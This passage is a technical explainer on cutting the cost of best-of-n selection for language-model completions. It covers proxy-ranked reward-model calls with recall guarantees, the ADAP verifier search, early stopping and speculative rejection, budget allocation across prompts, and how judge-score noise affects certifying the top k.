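The user sets a target, such as 90% recall, and an allowed chance of missing it, such as 5%. The cut-off needs a safety margin because one that just meets the target on the sample will often miss it on the full data. With a target of 90% precision, a method without a margin achieved less than 65% in over half its runs.

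SUPG assumes nothing about how good the proxy is. If the proxy is useless and the target is recall, the cut-off is so low that the search returns nearly everything. SUPG still uses the proxy to choose its sample, because an even sample would contain very few matching items. It samples items in proportion to the square root of their proxy scores and then reweights the results. It also spreads a tenth of the sampling weight evenly across all items in case the proxy is badly wrong.

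In best-of-n selection, only recall matters, because the developer can call the reward model on every candidate above the cut-off. The developer also needs to be able to tell from one call whether a candidate is wanted. Whether a candidate is in the top ten depends on all the other scores, so "wanted" has to mean reaching a fixed score, such as the 2.3 that marks the top ten in the running example.

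In *On Efficient Approximate Queries over Machine Learning Models*, Ding, Amer-Yahia and Lakshmanan (2023) look for the fewest resource-intensive checks that can meet a recall or precision target. If the developer knows the probability distribution of a check's result given the proxy's, their PQA method needs no checks at all. Otherwise, their CSC method checks a uniform random sample. For a recall target, it returns everything on the proxy list down to the lowest-ranked wanted item in the sample. This succeeds if the sample contains at least one member of the "core set", the wanted items that are far enough down the list. To use CSC, the developer has to know the size of this set.

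A small top k is difficult because it leaves few completions in the core set. To recall 90% of ten wanted completions, the search must reach the ninth of them on the proxy list. The core set therefore contains only the ninth and tenth, and the sample has to include at least one of these two.

| Completions | Wanted | Core set | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | about 780 |
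| 10,000 | 10 | 2 | about 7,800 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 11 | about 2,400 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 101 | about 2,900 |

The sample grows in proportion to n for a fixed k, but levels off at about 3,000 for the top 1%. The developer must also score every completion above the cut-off, and a better proxy reduces only this second part.

Weighted sampling, which samples an item more often the higher its proxy score, doesn't fully solve the problem. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) prove in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* that if few items are wanted, such a method can't both guarantee a recall target on every possible dataset and achieve high precision. Their method, BARGAIN, lets the user relax the guarantee by ignoring low proxy scores at which wanted items are rarer than some minimum density. In best-of-n selection, this means assuming that the proxy rarely gives a top completion a low score.

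Zeighami and colleagues also show that SUPG's guarantee can fail, because it relies on a normal approximation that becomes exact only as the sample grows without limit. In some of their tests, SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time, although the user had allowed a failure rate of only 10%. BARGAIN instead uses the betting test, which is valid for samples of any size.

Some newer systems have the same weakness. *ACTIS* covers database filters in which a small language model handles the clear cases and a large one handles the rest. Marchant and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on each of 42 benchmarks, with a target of 95% and an allowed failure rate of 5%. LOTUS demonstrably failed more often than allowed on 90.5% of the benchmarks, and ScaleDoc did so on 64.3%. Their own method and an extended version of BARGAIN did not do so on any benchmark. *Streaming Model Cascades for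 Semantic SQL* (2026) presents two other successors to SUPG. SUPG-IT aims to keep statistical guarantees, while GAMCAL instead learns to turn proxy scores into probabilities.

The benchmark most like a search for a small top k has 50,000 images, of which 0.1% are wanted. BARGAIN and the version of ACTIS with a finite-sample proof checked all 50,000. The main version of ACTIS, which uses weighted sampling, checked 19.6%. Its guarantee is weaker in theory because it relies on a large-sample approximation with added safeguards, but its failure rate never exceeded 4.3% when 5% was allowed. Without the safeguards, the failure rate reached 23.2%.

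### One acceptable completion

A developer may want just one completion that passes a reliable but resource-intensive check, such as a program that passes a set of hidden tests. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study how to find one using the fewest total resources. In their setting, the reward model is the proxy because its scores take few resources to compute, and a "verifier" runs the check.

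Let $c_d$ be the cost of drawing and scoring one completion and $c_v$ the cost of one check. For a given prompt, let h(x) be the chance that a completion with score x passes. Suppose first that the developer knows h and the distribution of scores. Write J for the expected cost of the whole search under the best possible rule. A successful check ends the search, while a failed one leaves the developer where they started, with an expected J still to pay. A check is therefore worthwhile if $h(x)\,J > c_v$, or in other words if the chance of passing exceeds $\tau = c_v/J$. Each draw must also earn back its own cost on average, which determines τ:

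$$c_v\, E[\max(h(X) - \tau,\, 0)] = \tau\, c_d.$$

The best rule is to check a completion immediately if its chance of passing is above τ, and otherwise to discard it for good.

For example, suppose a draw takes 1 unit of compute and a check takes 10. A tenth of completions get a high score and pass half the time, and the rest pass 2% of the time. Checking only the high scorers takes 2 units per draw on average and succeeds on 5% of draws, so the expected compute to get a pass, J, is 40 units and τ is 0.25. Checking everything would take about 162 units. If a draw took 30 units instead, checking everything would take slightly less compute than checking only the high scorers, 588 units compared with 620.

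### How ADAP works without knowing the pass rates

In practice, the developer knows neither h nor the distribution of scores. The algorithm that Dughmi and colleagues propose, ADAP, works in rounds with a growing budget:

1. Draw a batch of new completions and add them to the pool of unchecked ones.
2. Rank the pool by score and check completions from the top, up to the round's limit.
3. Stop at the first pass. Otherwise, remove the failures from the pool and start a larger round.

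If a check takes ten times as much compute as a draw, the first round draws 8 completions and checks up to 6. The second draws 32 more and checks up to 12, and the third draws 64 more and checks up to 24. After that, the number of new draws and the limit on checks both double every round. Easy prompts therefore use little compute, and hard ones get a large search, without anyone having to predict their difficulty.

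ADAP's guarantee assumes one thing about the scores, that for each prompt a higher score never lowers the chance of passing (monotonicity). The chance may rise steeply, slowly or not at all. Monotonicity is a much weaker assumption than a fixed error limit, which restricts every completion, because it allows the highest-scoring completion to fail and a low-scoring one to pass.

Given this assumption, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best rule for someone who knows h and the score distribution. The proof compares ADAP with a search that uses a fixed cut-off on the score. Rounding that search's numbers of draws and checks to powers of two raises the cost by at most a factor of 4. A round can cost up to 16 times its nominal budget, because ADAP draws and checks extra completions to make success likely. Beyond the right round itself, the earlier rounds together add at most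 the cost of one round, and the later ones, which quickly become unlikely, add at most 0.405 of a round. Multiplying these factors gives 4 × 16 × 2.405, or about 153.9.

ADAP's guarantee is better than the bound for checking every completion immediately only when a check costs more than 153 times as much as a draw. Any method has to keep drawing until a completion passes, so checking each one immediately has a total cost of at most $1 + c_v/c_d$ times the minimum, whatever the scores mean. If a check costs ten times as much as a draw, that factor is 11.

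When checks are that expensive, a method can't come close to the minimum without some assumption about the scores. Suppose m different scores are equally common, and only completions with one particular score pass. Someone who knows which score it is draws about m completions and makes one check. Anyone else has to try the scores one by one, which takes at least m/2 checks on average. Dughmi and colleagues deduce that, in the worst case, every method costs at least

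$$\tfrac14 \min(m,\; c_v/c_d)$$

times the minimum. The largest m for which such a trap can exist is the "centred star number". With no restriction on h, it is infinite, so if a check costs 1,000 times as much as a draw, every method sometimes pays at least 250 times the minimum. Monotonicity removes the trap. If completions with one score always pass, so do those with any higher score, and m can't exceed 1.

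### ADAP's results

Dughmi and colleagues tested ADAP on mathematics contest problems, where the verifier compared the final answer with the published one, and on programming problems with hidden tests. A language model wrote 512 completions for each problem, and each check counted as much as ten draws.

| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable problems | 27 | 83 |
| Completions drawn by ADAP, average | 273.5 | 140.4 |
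| Checks made by ADAP, average | 154.6 | 60.7 |
| Cost of the best fixed policy relative to ADAP | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| Success rate of a fixed policy with ADAP's budget | 74.4% | 88.0% |

ADAP made 57 checks for every 100 completions drawn in mathematics and 43 in coding, so the proxy score let it skip the check for only about half of the completions. The fixed policy uses the same number of completions and the same number of checks for every problem. The table shows the least compute with which it solved every problem, with both numbers chosen in hindsight.

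Much of ADAP's advantage comes from adapting to difficulty. A fixed policy has to use enough compute on every problem to solve the hardest one. When the researchers sorted the problems into five classes by their known pass rates and gave each class its own fixed policy, compute fell to 0.87 times ADAP's in mathematics and 1.07 times in coding. ADAP doesn't need those pass rates, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

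The results cover only problems for which at least one of the 512 completions was correct: 27 of 60 in mathematics and 83 of 329 in coding. ADAP's success rate of 100% partly reflects this selection. On a prompt the generator can't solve, ADAP would never stop, so a developer has to limit the number of reward-model calls.

The monotonicity assumption fits the coding data better than the mathematics data. In coding, a random correct completion outscored a random incorrect one 86.5% of the time on average. In mathematics, the average was 59.7%, and only 70% of the problems were above the 50% expected from guessing. If the pass rate never fell as the score rose, every problem would reach at least 50%, so the assumption probably fails on some of the other 30%, though estimates are noisy for problems with few correct completions. ADAP still solved these problems because a bad ranking delays a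 correct answer without removing it from the pool.

A developer could use the same algorithm to make fewer reward-model calls by ranking completions with a proxy that takes less compute and using "the reward-model score is at least 2" as the check. Monotonicity then means that a higher proxy score p never lowers the chance of passing the check, which is true of jointly normal scores with any positive correlation. This would find one good completion but not the top k.

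### Using the proxy to cancel noise

A proxy can also save work without ranking anything, if each expensive result is noisy. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy*, study the search for the option with the highest average reward when every trial also produces a cheap proxy score. The developer knows the proxy's average for each option, because proxy scores are cheap to collect in advance. If a trial gives reward X and proxy score Y, and the proxy's average for that option is μ, the developer uses

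$$X - \beta\,(Y - \mu)$$

in place of X. On average, the correction is zero, so it adds no bias even if the proxy's average is far from the true reward. But when the proxy score is unusually high in a given trial, the reward probably is too, and the correction removes part of that luck. If both have a variance of 1, the best choice is β = ρ, which reduces the variance to $1-\rho^2$. The number of trials falls by about the same factor, to 51% for ρ = 0.7 and 19% for ρ = 0.9.

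The developer has to learn ρ from the same expensive trials. Plugging in an estimate can understate the remaining noise and stop the search too early. Ma and colleagues' algorithm, PROBE, uses an upper limit on the remaining noise instead. They prove that it keeps the chosen error probability if rewards and proxy scores are jointly normal. In a simulation based on car-loan pricing data, proxy scores shortened the search by up to 61%.

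This saves no reward-model calls if the reward model's scores have no noise. It could help if r were a completion's average grade over many test questions. A small judge could grade every completion on all the questions, and a larger judge could grade every completion on a random sample of them. The small judge's grades would then correct for a sample with unusually easy or hard questions.

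## What if generating completions costs more than scoring them?

When generation takes most of the compute, skipping reward-model calls saves very little. In one set of measurements, scoring 32 completions with a small reward model took 2% as much compute as writing them, so skipping every call would have saved only about 2% of the total. Early stopping is worthwhile when scoring a completion takes about as many resources as writing it, or more, as with human raters and verifiers that write out their reasoning. Otherwise, a developer can save more by abandoning some completions before they finish or generating fewer. These methods are designed to find one high-scoring completion, though, and can't guarantee the top k of a given pool.

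### The break-even point

Let $c_g$ be the cost of generating one completion, $c_p$ the cost of its proxy score and $c_r$ the cost of one reward-model call. A developer who generates n completions and makes m calls pays

$$n\,(c_g + c_p) + m\,c_r.$$

Plain best-of-n costs $n(c_g + c_r)$. The proxy ranking therefore pays for itself if

$$\frac{c_p}{c_r} < 1 - \frac{m}{n}.$$

For example, a proxy that costs a tenth as much as a call has to remove more than a tenth of the calls. The cost of generation doesn't affect this condition, but it does affect how much the saving is worth. If the proxy costs almost nothing, the developer saves this share of the total:

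$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)\frac{c_r}{c_g + c_r}.$$

Skipping reward-model calls can save at most the share of total compute that goes to scoring. That share is close to 1 if the completions already exist, for example when a developer rescores an old pool with a new reward model.

### A reward model that reads each completion once

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured the compute and time needed to generate and score solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. A generator with 32 billion parameters produced 32 solutions to each problem, and a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters scored them. Generation took $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations on average, and scoring took $4.1 \times 10^{14}$, or 2.0% as many. On one GPU, generation took 1,434 seconds and scoring took 1.66 seconds,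 about 0.1% as long. The relative difference is larger for time because the generator produces tokens one at a time, while the reward model processes all the tokens of a completion together.

In the running example with ρ = 0.7, the developer needs 137 reward-model calls for a 95% chance of scoring the best of 1,000 completions. If each call takes 2% as much computation as generating a completion, skipping the other 863 calls saves 1.7% of the total, enough to generate 17 more completions. Those would raise the expected best score by about 0.005 standard deviations, but the 5% chance of missing the best completion lowers it by roughly 0.01, so the developer does better by scoring all 1,000.

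These figures depend on the reward model being small. It had about a twentieth of the generator's parameters, and it didn't read the long reasoning before each final solution. A language model does roughly the same arithmetic for each token it reads as for each token it writes, so a reward model as large as the generator would need about as many operations to read a whole completion as the generator needed to write it. One with 72 billion parameters would need about nine times as many as an 8-billion-parameter generator. Scoring can therefore take a large share of the arithmetic even when it takes a small share of the time.

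Scores that take little compute can also be used for a weighted vote, which early stopping would prevent because the vote needs a score for every completion. The vote adds up the scores of all solutions that gave the same answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. On AIME 2025, Montgomery and colleagues got 68.8% of problems right this way, compared with 60.8% by choosing the highest-scoring of 32 solutions and 66.6% by choosing the most common answer without any scores.

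### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

Some verifiers are language models that write an argument about a solution before giving a verdict. Montgomery and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter one, Heimdall. Checking each of the 32 solutions once took $3.1 \times 10^{16}$ operations, over 50% more than generating them. Checking each one twice took 3,424 seconds, while generating them took 1,434.

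With one check per completion, scoring makes up 61% of the total computation, so making 137 reward-model calls instead of 1,000 cuts the total by 52%. With the original amount of computation, the developer could then search just over twice as many completions, which would raise the expected best score by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Averaging several checks makes scoring even more expensive. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give the cost of S solutions with V checks each, in units of one solution, as

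$$C = S\,(1 + \lambda V),$$

where λ is the length of a check relative to the length of a solution. They used λ = 1 for an ordinary model that they prompted to check solutions, and λ = 2 for one that they fine-tuned to do so. With λ = 2 and 32 checks, a solution takes 1 unit to write and 64 to check. Checking only 137 of 1,000 solutions would reduce the average from 65 units per solution to about 10.

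Skipping checks also becomes more valuable as the compute budget $C$ grows. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the budget, a developer would generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often, so checking would take up a larger share of the total.

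The extra checking may not be worth the computation. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the fine-tuned verifier of Singhi and colleagues needed 8 times as much computation as majority voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%. Montgomery and colleagues found that, with 13.8 minutes per problem, their small reward model combined with voting was up to 15.3% more accurate than Heimdall. In both comparisons, the verifier checked every solution, so a good proxy ranking would narrow the gap. But a developer should try majority voting before trying to reduce the computation a verifier uses.

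### Test suites and human raters

Human rating can cost far more than generation. Suppose a completion costs 2 cents to generate and a rater charges $5 to judge it. Generating and rating 1,000 completions costs $5,020. Generating all 1,000 but rating only the 137 that the proxy ranks highest costs $705. The developer could also generate 10,000 completions for $200 and rate the top 640 for $3,200, for a total of $3,400, which is still well below $5,020.

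Test suites vary more, since some finish in a second and others take hours on many machines. This table assumes a suite that costs ten times as much as a completion, the ratio Dughmi and colleagues used in their experiments. It treats the proxy as free.

| How the developer scores a completion | Cost relative to generating it | Largest possible saving | Saving with 137 calls for 1,000 completions |
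|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward model, measured in time | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Small reward model, measured in computation | 0.02 | 2% | 1.7% |
| Reward model as large as the generator, in computation | 1 | 50% | 43% |
| One written-out check | 1.55 | 61% | 52% |
| Test suite | 10 | 91% | 78% |
| 32 written-out checks | 64 | 98% | 85% |
| Human rater | 250 | 99.6% | 86% |

### Abandoning unfinished completions

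In the first two rows, only generating less text would save much. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* introduced one way to do this in 2024, using the reward model itself to score unfinished completions:

1. Start so many completions that they would fill the GPU's memory long before they were finished.
2. When memory is nearly full, score every unfinished completion with the reward model.
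3. Drop a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half, and continue the rest.
4. Repeat until all the remaining completions are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

Stopping low-scoring responses partway through works only if early scores predict final ones. In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 1,000 responses to a prompt, and a reward model scored each one after its first 256 tokens. Stopping every response that then scored below the eventual best one would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens. But this cut-off is known only in hindsight, and a developer who guesses too high will drop the best response.

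*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* found the correlation of more than 0.9 after 64 tokens for single reasoning steps, which are much shorter than whole responses. It also compares scores halfway through a step with scores at its end for two reward models, and the fits correspond to correlations of about 0.79 and 0.85. If every token added an independent and equally variable amount to the score, the correlation after τ of L tokens would be $\sqrt{\tau/L}$, or 0.71 at the halfway point. Both correlations are higher than that, so early tokens seem somewhat more informative than later ones.

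In the reported experiments, plain best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach the reward that Speculative Rejection reached on one GPU in a similar time. In comparisons against best-of-120 judged by GPT-4-Turbo, Speculative Rejection won 66.2% of the time on average, while best-of-3,840 won 62.9%. Some of the speed advantage may come from software, because the researchers wrote an efficient inference system for their method and ran best-of-n with a standard library function. The gains were smaller for a model that wrote short responses, since memory filled up less often.

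Speculative Rejection can use more reward-model calls than plain best-of-n. If it drops half of the completions each round, it makes n calls in the first round, n/2 in the second and n/4 in the third, so the total approaches 2n. The reduction in generation justifies these extra calls when the reward model is small, but not when it is a verifier that writes out its reasoning.

There is also no certainty that the best completion survives, because a response can start badly and end well. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* gives a limit on this risk for a related method, which builds solutions step by step and drops weak candidates partway through each step. If Δ is the smallest gap between the best candidate's expected early score and any other's, and σ measures the noise, the chance of dropping the best of N candidates is at most

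$$(N-1)\,e^{-\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}.$$

For N = 64, keeping this limit below 5% requires a gap of more than five times the noise. Completions of the same prompt rarely differ by that much, so the formula usually gives little information about the actual risk. In the experiments, the method used 1.4 to 9 times less computation with no loss of accuracy on mathematics problems.

### Choosing one completion after a few dozen tokens

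Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, remove the reward model. Their method, ST-BoN, starts N completions and continues them until no two are identical, then generates 20 more tokens of each. At each of these 20 tokens, it summarises how each completion's hidden states change from layer to layer and picks the completion whose summary is closest to the others'. It then finishes only the completion it picked most often.

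In one example, all five completions differed from one another after 18 tokens, so ST-BoN chose one after 38. The finished response had 359 tokens. If all five would have been that long, ST-BoN generated 511 tokens instead of 1,795, or 72% fewer. Wang and colleagues report that ST-BoN matched full best-of-n's performance with 70% to 80% less compute, or improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points with the same compute.

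ST-BoN, like majority voting, assumes that a completion is more likely to be right if it resembles the others, so it offers no guarantee on prompts where most completions make the same mistake. It also can't identify the completion that a particular reward model would score highest, because it doesn't use a reward model. It leaves the developer with one finished completion instead of k.

### Deciding whether to draw another completion

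A developer can instead finish every completion but generate fewer. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as a "Pandora's box" problem, in which someone pays to open boxes containing unknown prizes and keeps the best prize found. Each new completion is a box, and its reward-model score is the prize.

If the developer knows the distribution of scores, the best rule uses an index τ, defined by

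$$E[\max(r - \tau,\, 0)] = c,$$

where c is the cost of drawing and scoring one completion, in the same units as the score. If the best score so far equals τ, the expected improvement from one more draw exactly covers its cost. The developer therefore keeps drawing while the best score is below τ and stops once it reaches τ.

In the running example, a cost of 0.0085 standard deviations per completion gives an index of 2. The developer stops at the first completion that scores at least 2, which takes 44 completions on average and gives an expected score of 2.37. A fixed best-of-n would need about 69 completions for the same expected score. The rule uses 36% fewer completions on average because it stops early when a good one comes early and continues when none does.

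In practice, the developer has to estimate the index from the scores seen so far. Kalayci and colleagues' algorithm keeps an upper confidence limit on the index and stops when the best score exceeds it. Because raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, the algorithm first converts each score into an estimated chance that a user would accept the response, based on how the score compares with the prompt's 99th percentile. It estimates the upper tail by fitting an exponential curve to the exponentials of the scores above the median.

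The algorithm's guarantee limits how much worse it does on average than the best rule for someone who knows the distribution. If the scores themselves follow an exponential distribution, the shortfall is at most about the size of the average score, apart from logarithmic factors and as long as the confidence limits hold. That limit is loose, but in experiments on 200 prompts with four generators and two reward models, the algorithm needed 15% to 35% fewer completions than fixed best-of-n for the same average acceptance rate.

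### Stopping at an acceptable completion

To use the index rule, a developer must decide how much reward a unit of computation is worth. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, avoid this decision by changing how they train the reward model. Annotators choose between two responses but can also reject both, so a score above 0 means a response is more likely than not to be acceptable. A developer with a budget of 32 completions can then draw them in smaller batches, called mini-N loops, and stop after the first batch that contains an acceptable one.

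A fixed threshold of 0 made generation 22% faster on average. But the more completions the developer draws for a hard prompt, the more likely at least one unacceptable completion will score above 0. In ordinary best-of-n, these false acceptances rose from 104 of 1,000 prompts with one completion per prompt to 210 with 32.

Rho and Lee therefore offer a second setting, with a threshold that rises with the number of completions drawn. They collect scores for prompts that the generator rarely answers acceptably, and write F(x) for the share of these scores that are at most x. After N completions, the threshold $\tau_N$ satisfies

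$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0).$$

The threshold rises with the number of completions, so that the best of N is no more likely to pass than a single completion was to score above 0. It was 0.26 after 4 completions and 0.75 after 32. With two batches of 16, false acceptances fell by 70%, from 210 to 63, while the average true score fell only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466. A developer can't get both the 22% and the 70% improvements, because they come from different thresholds. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from a generator with 270 million parameters continuing film reviews, with a sentiment classifier standing in for the annotators.

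### Dividing a budget among several prompts

A developer with many prompts to answer can generate fewer completions for easy prompts and more for hard ones. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025), also known as AdaBoN, does this in two stages. It first divides most of the budget (75% in the main experiments) evenly among the prompts and uses the resulting scores to estimate each prompt's score distribution. It then assigns the remaining completions one at a time to whichever prompt has the largest expected gain.

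Their simplest example has two prompts that share 50 completions. A completion is right 95% of the time for one prompt and 5% of the time for the other. An even split solves 1.72 prompts on average. Drawing 10 completions for each prompt first, then giving the other 30 to a prompt that is still unsolved, raises the average to 1.87.

In tests on batches of five prompts, with an average of 120 completions per prompt, AdaBoN beat an even split of the same budget in more than 75% of batches for every pair of generator and reward model. It was also competitive with even splits with 20% larger budgets. The assignment step is optimal if the estimated distributions are right, but there is no separate guarantee for each prompt. Jacobson and colleagues point out that AdaBoN has no advantage with a single prompt, because the whole remaining budget goes to that prompt and the second stage only adds a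 delay.

### Taking the waiting time into account

Drawing completions one at a time saves computation but can make users wait longer. In timings from Montgomery and colleagues, generating one solution took 273 seconds and generating four in parallel took 288. Generating four one after another would take about 1,092 seconds.

Jacobson and colleagues limit the search to two batches for this reason. Their method replaces each score with its percentile among all the responses the generator might write to that prompt. If the best completion in the first batch is at percentile u, written as a fraction, a second batch of N completions has an expected improvement of

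$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}.$$

For N = 20, the expected improvement from a second batch is 0.019 if u is 0.95, but only 0.001 if u is 0.99. The method draws a second batch only if this improvement outweighs the expected computation and waiting time. If the first batch was slow, perhaps because the server was busy, the second probably will be too, so the method requires a larger improvement.

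In simulations with no penalty for waiting, the method matched best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer completions. Using the true percentiles instead of estimating them from the first batch would have raised the saving to 25.0%. Also drawing completions one at a time would have raised it to 48.75%.

When waiting time counts, the savings depend on how the server's processing time changes with batch size. When batch time was proportional to batch size and waiting time was weighted heavily, the method reduced the combined cost by 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version that ignored the measured time. When every batch took the same time regardless of size, the method saved almost nothing, because two batches took twice as long as one. All these results come from simulated waiting times, not a running server.

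### Combining both kinds of saving

The threshold methods from earlier sections identify the top k completions in a pool, so they need the pool to be finished first. The methods in this section leave some completions unfinished or never start them, so how those would have scored is unknown.

| Method | What it stops | Signal | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold over a fixed pool | Reward-model calls | Proxy scores and a limit on their error | The exact top k, if the error limit holds |
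| Speculative Rejection | Weak completions, partway through | Reward-model scores of unfinished text | No certainty that the best survives |
| ST-BoN | All completions but one | Agreement between hidden states | None |
| Pandora's box rule | Further draws | Best score so far | Near-optimal expected score minus cost, under assumptions about the distribution |
| Mini-N loops | Further batches | A score above the acceptance threshold | A calibrated limit on false acceptances for hard prompts |
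| AdaBoN | Further draws for easy prompts | Estimated gain for each prompt | Best assignment if the estimates are right |
| Two-batch rule | The second batch | Best percentile and measured waiting time | Best two-batch decision if the estimates are right |

A developer can combine the two approaches by working in batches. They generate a batch, rank it with the proxy, and call the reward model from the top of the ranking until the threshold rule stops the scoring. They then use the best score to decide whether to draw another batch. If the threshold rule has found the true best of the batch and the developer already knows the index, they make the same decision as they would after scoring every completion. ADAP, from the previous section, also alternates between drawing and checking, but only to find one acceptable completion.

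The combination is harder if the developer has to estimate the index. The reward model has mostly scored completions that the proxy ranked highly, so these scores are higher than typical. A distribution fitted to them would make further draws look too promising, and the search would run too long. The developer can get a fair sample by calling the reward model on a few randomly chosen completions.

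A developer can also use two scorers. A small reward model drops weak completions partway through generation and ranks those that finish. A verifier that writes out its reasoning then checks them in that order. The threshold's guarantee covers only the survivors. If the best completion has a 95% chance of surviving and the search has a 95% chance of finding the best survivor, the developer gets the best of the original pool at least 90% of the time.

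Combining fewer scoring calls with a rule that stops generation early is most useful when generation and scoring have similar costs. If generating one completion costs one unit, generating 1,000 completions and giving each one written-out check costs 2,550 units. Checking only 137 of them reduces the total to 1,212, and generation accounts for 82% of that. A stopping rule that also avoided generating a quarter of the completions would bring the total to roughly 920. With the small reward model, the total is 1,020 units before any calls are skipped, and skipping the same calls saves only 17, so the developer should concentrate on generating fewer completions.

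## What does noise in the reward model do to the selected completions?

Random error in the reward model makes the exact top k harder to confirm and less useful. If repeated calls give the same completion different scores, finding which of two nearly tied completions scores higher on average can take thousands of calls, more than a proxy ranking saves. If the scores are repeatable but correlate only weakly with true quality, the highest scorer is often not the best completion. Scoring only the 100 completions that a decent proxy ranks highest then gives a winner almost as good as scoring all 1,000.

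### Two kinds of noise

Noise in a reward model's scores can be non-repeatable or repeatable. Non-repeatable noise changes from call to call, so averaging over more calls reduces it. A conventional reward model has very little, because it returns practically the same score each time it reads a completion. A language model that writes out its reasoning first may have more, because it samples that reasoning at random. Scores also vary if a different judge handles each call. Repeatable noise is random error in a completion's score, relative to its true quality u, that stays the same on every call, so more calls to the same model don't reduce it. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports the two separately, as a judge's agreement with itself and its agreement with human ratings. Neither kind, as defined here, favours a particular type of completion, so a bias such as a preference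 for long answers is a separate problem.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models score 58 responses 50 times each on a scale of 1 to 10. Repeated scores of the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6, and this variation made up 44.7% of the total variance. In head-to-head comparisons, removing the deliberate randomness from the judges' sampling cut the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's usual verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other.

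In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judge models from Google and Anthropic ten times on the same comparisons, without deliberate randomness. Two runs disagreed on between 0.13% and 9.7% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the benchmark. On comparisons where a judge's verdict changed at least once across the ten runs, two runs disagreed 34% to 40% of the time. The main judge still ranked the same five models at the top in every run, because each ranking averaged hundreds of verdicts. Best-of-n selection makes a separate choice for each prompt, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging.

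*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) has the closest test to best-of-n. One judge scored eight outputs for each of 39 tables in three separate rounds. The set of top-scoring outputs was the same in all three rounds for only 41% of the tables. Ties explain part of the disagreement, since always taking the earliest of the tied outputs gave the same choice in all three rounds for 64% of the tables.

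Other judges are much steadier. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), nine of 12 essay-scoring judges reached a reliability of 0.8 with a single call, and the other three needed two. But the essays varied widely in quality, so a given amount of noise mattered less than it would among completions of one prompt, which are usually closer in quality.

A developer can measure the noise for their own prompts by scoring each of a prompt's completions several times, as *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a family of language models, describes. The variance among one completion's scores is the noise. Subtracting it from the variance of single scores across completions leaves the real spread. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the real spread. Yagubyan's figures give a σ of about 0.9, although they compare responses to different questions. In the *Office Comprehension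 Benchmark* (2026), sampling new responses moved a model's score 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as judging the same responses again, so σ was roughly 0.3 to 0.6. The calculations below use 0.5.

### How noisy calls change the certificate

With non-repeatable noise, the top k has to mean the k completions with the highest average scores over many calls. A single call no longer reveals a completion's exact score. After s calls, the developer has a 95% interval around the mean of

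$$\pm\, 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{s}}.$$

Halving the interval therefore takes four times as many calls.

When the reward model is noisy, the ACE algorithm from *Top-k on a Budget* still compares the weakest provisional winner with the strongest outsider. But each reward-model call only narrows the interval for a completion's score instead of fixing the score exactly, so the algorithm may have to score the same two completions many times.

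The proof can now fail in two ways, because either a proxy interval or a reward-model interval may be wrong. *Top-k on a Budget* handles this by splitting the permitted chance of failure:

$$\delta = \delta_{\text{proxy}} + \delta_{\text{reward}}.$$

Suppose the developer permits a 5% chance of error and splits it evenly between the proxy's limits and the reward model's intervals. With 1,000 completions, each interval may fail with probability 0.0025%. The proxy's limits only rise from 3.89 standard deviations above the prediction to 4.06. The reward model's intervals grow from 1.96 standard errors to 4.21, and restoring their original width takes 4.6 times as many calls. The intervals must be wider still if the developer checks them after every call, for the same reason that repeated audits need a stricter test.

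### What it takes to separate a near-tie

Two completions whose average scores differ by g have separate 95% intervals once

$$s > \left(\frac{3.92\,\sigma}{g}\right)^2.$$

In the running example, the best and second-best of the 1,000 completions are typically about 0.3 apart, so separating them takes 43 calls each. The tenth and eleventh are only about 0.04 apart, so they need 2,400 calls each, or 4,800 in total. For k = 10, a proxy with ρ = 0.7 saved 490 of the 1,000 calls needed to score every completion once. Separating this one pair would therefore take about ten times as many calls as the proxy saved, even before the developer makes the intervals strict enough for 1,000 completions.

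Estimates based on the typical gap are also too low. In roughly one pool in ten, the gap between the top two completions is less than a tenth of its average, and separating them takes over 100 times as many calls as an average gap would. Very small gaps are common enough that the expected number of calls per pool is infinite. A developer with a noisy judge therefore needs an additive margin, which means accepting any completion whose score is within a fixed distance of the best. With a margin of 0.2, even an exact tie needs at most 96 calls for each of the two completions.

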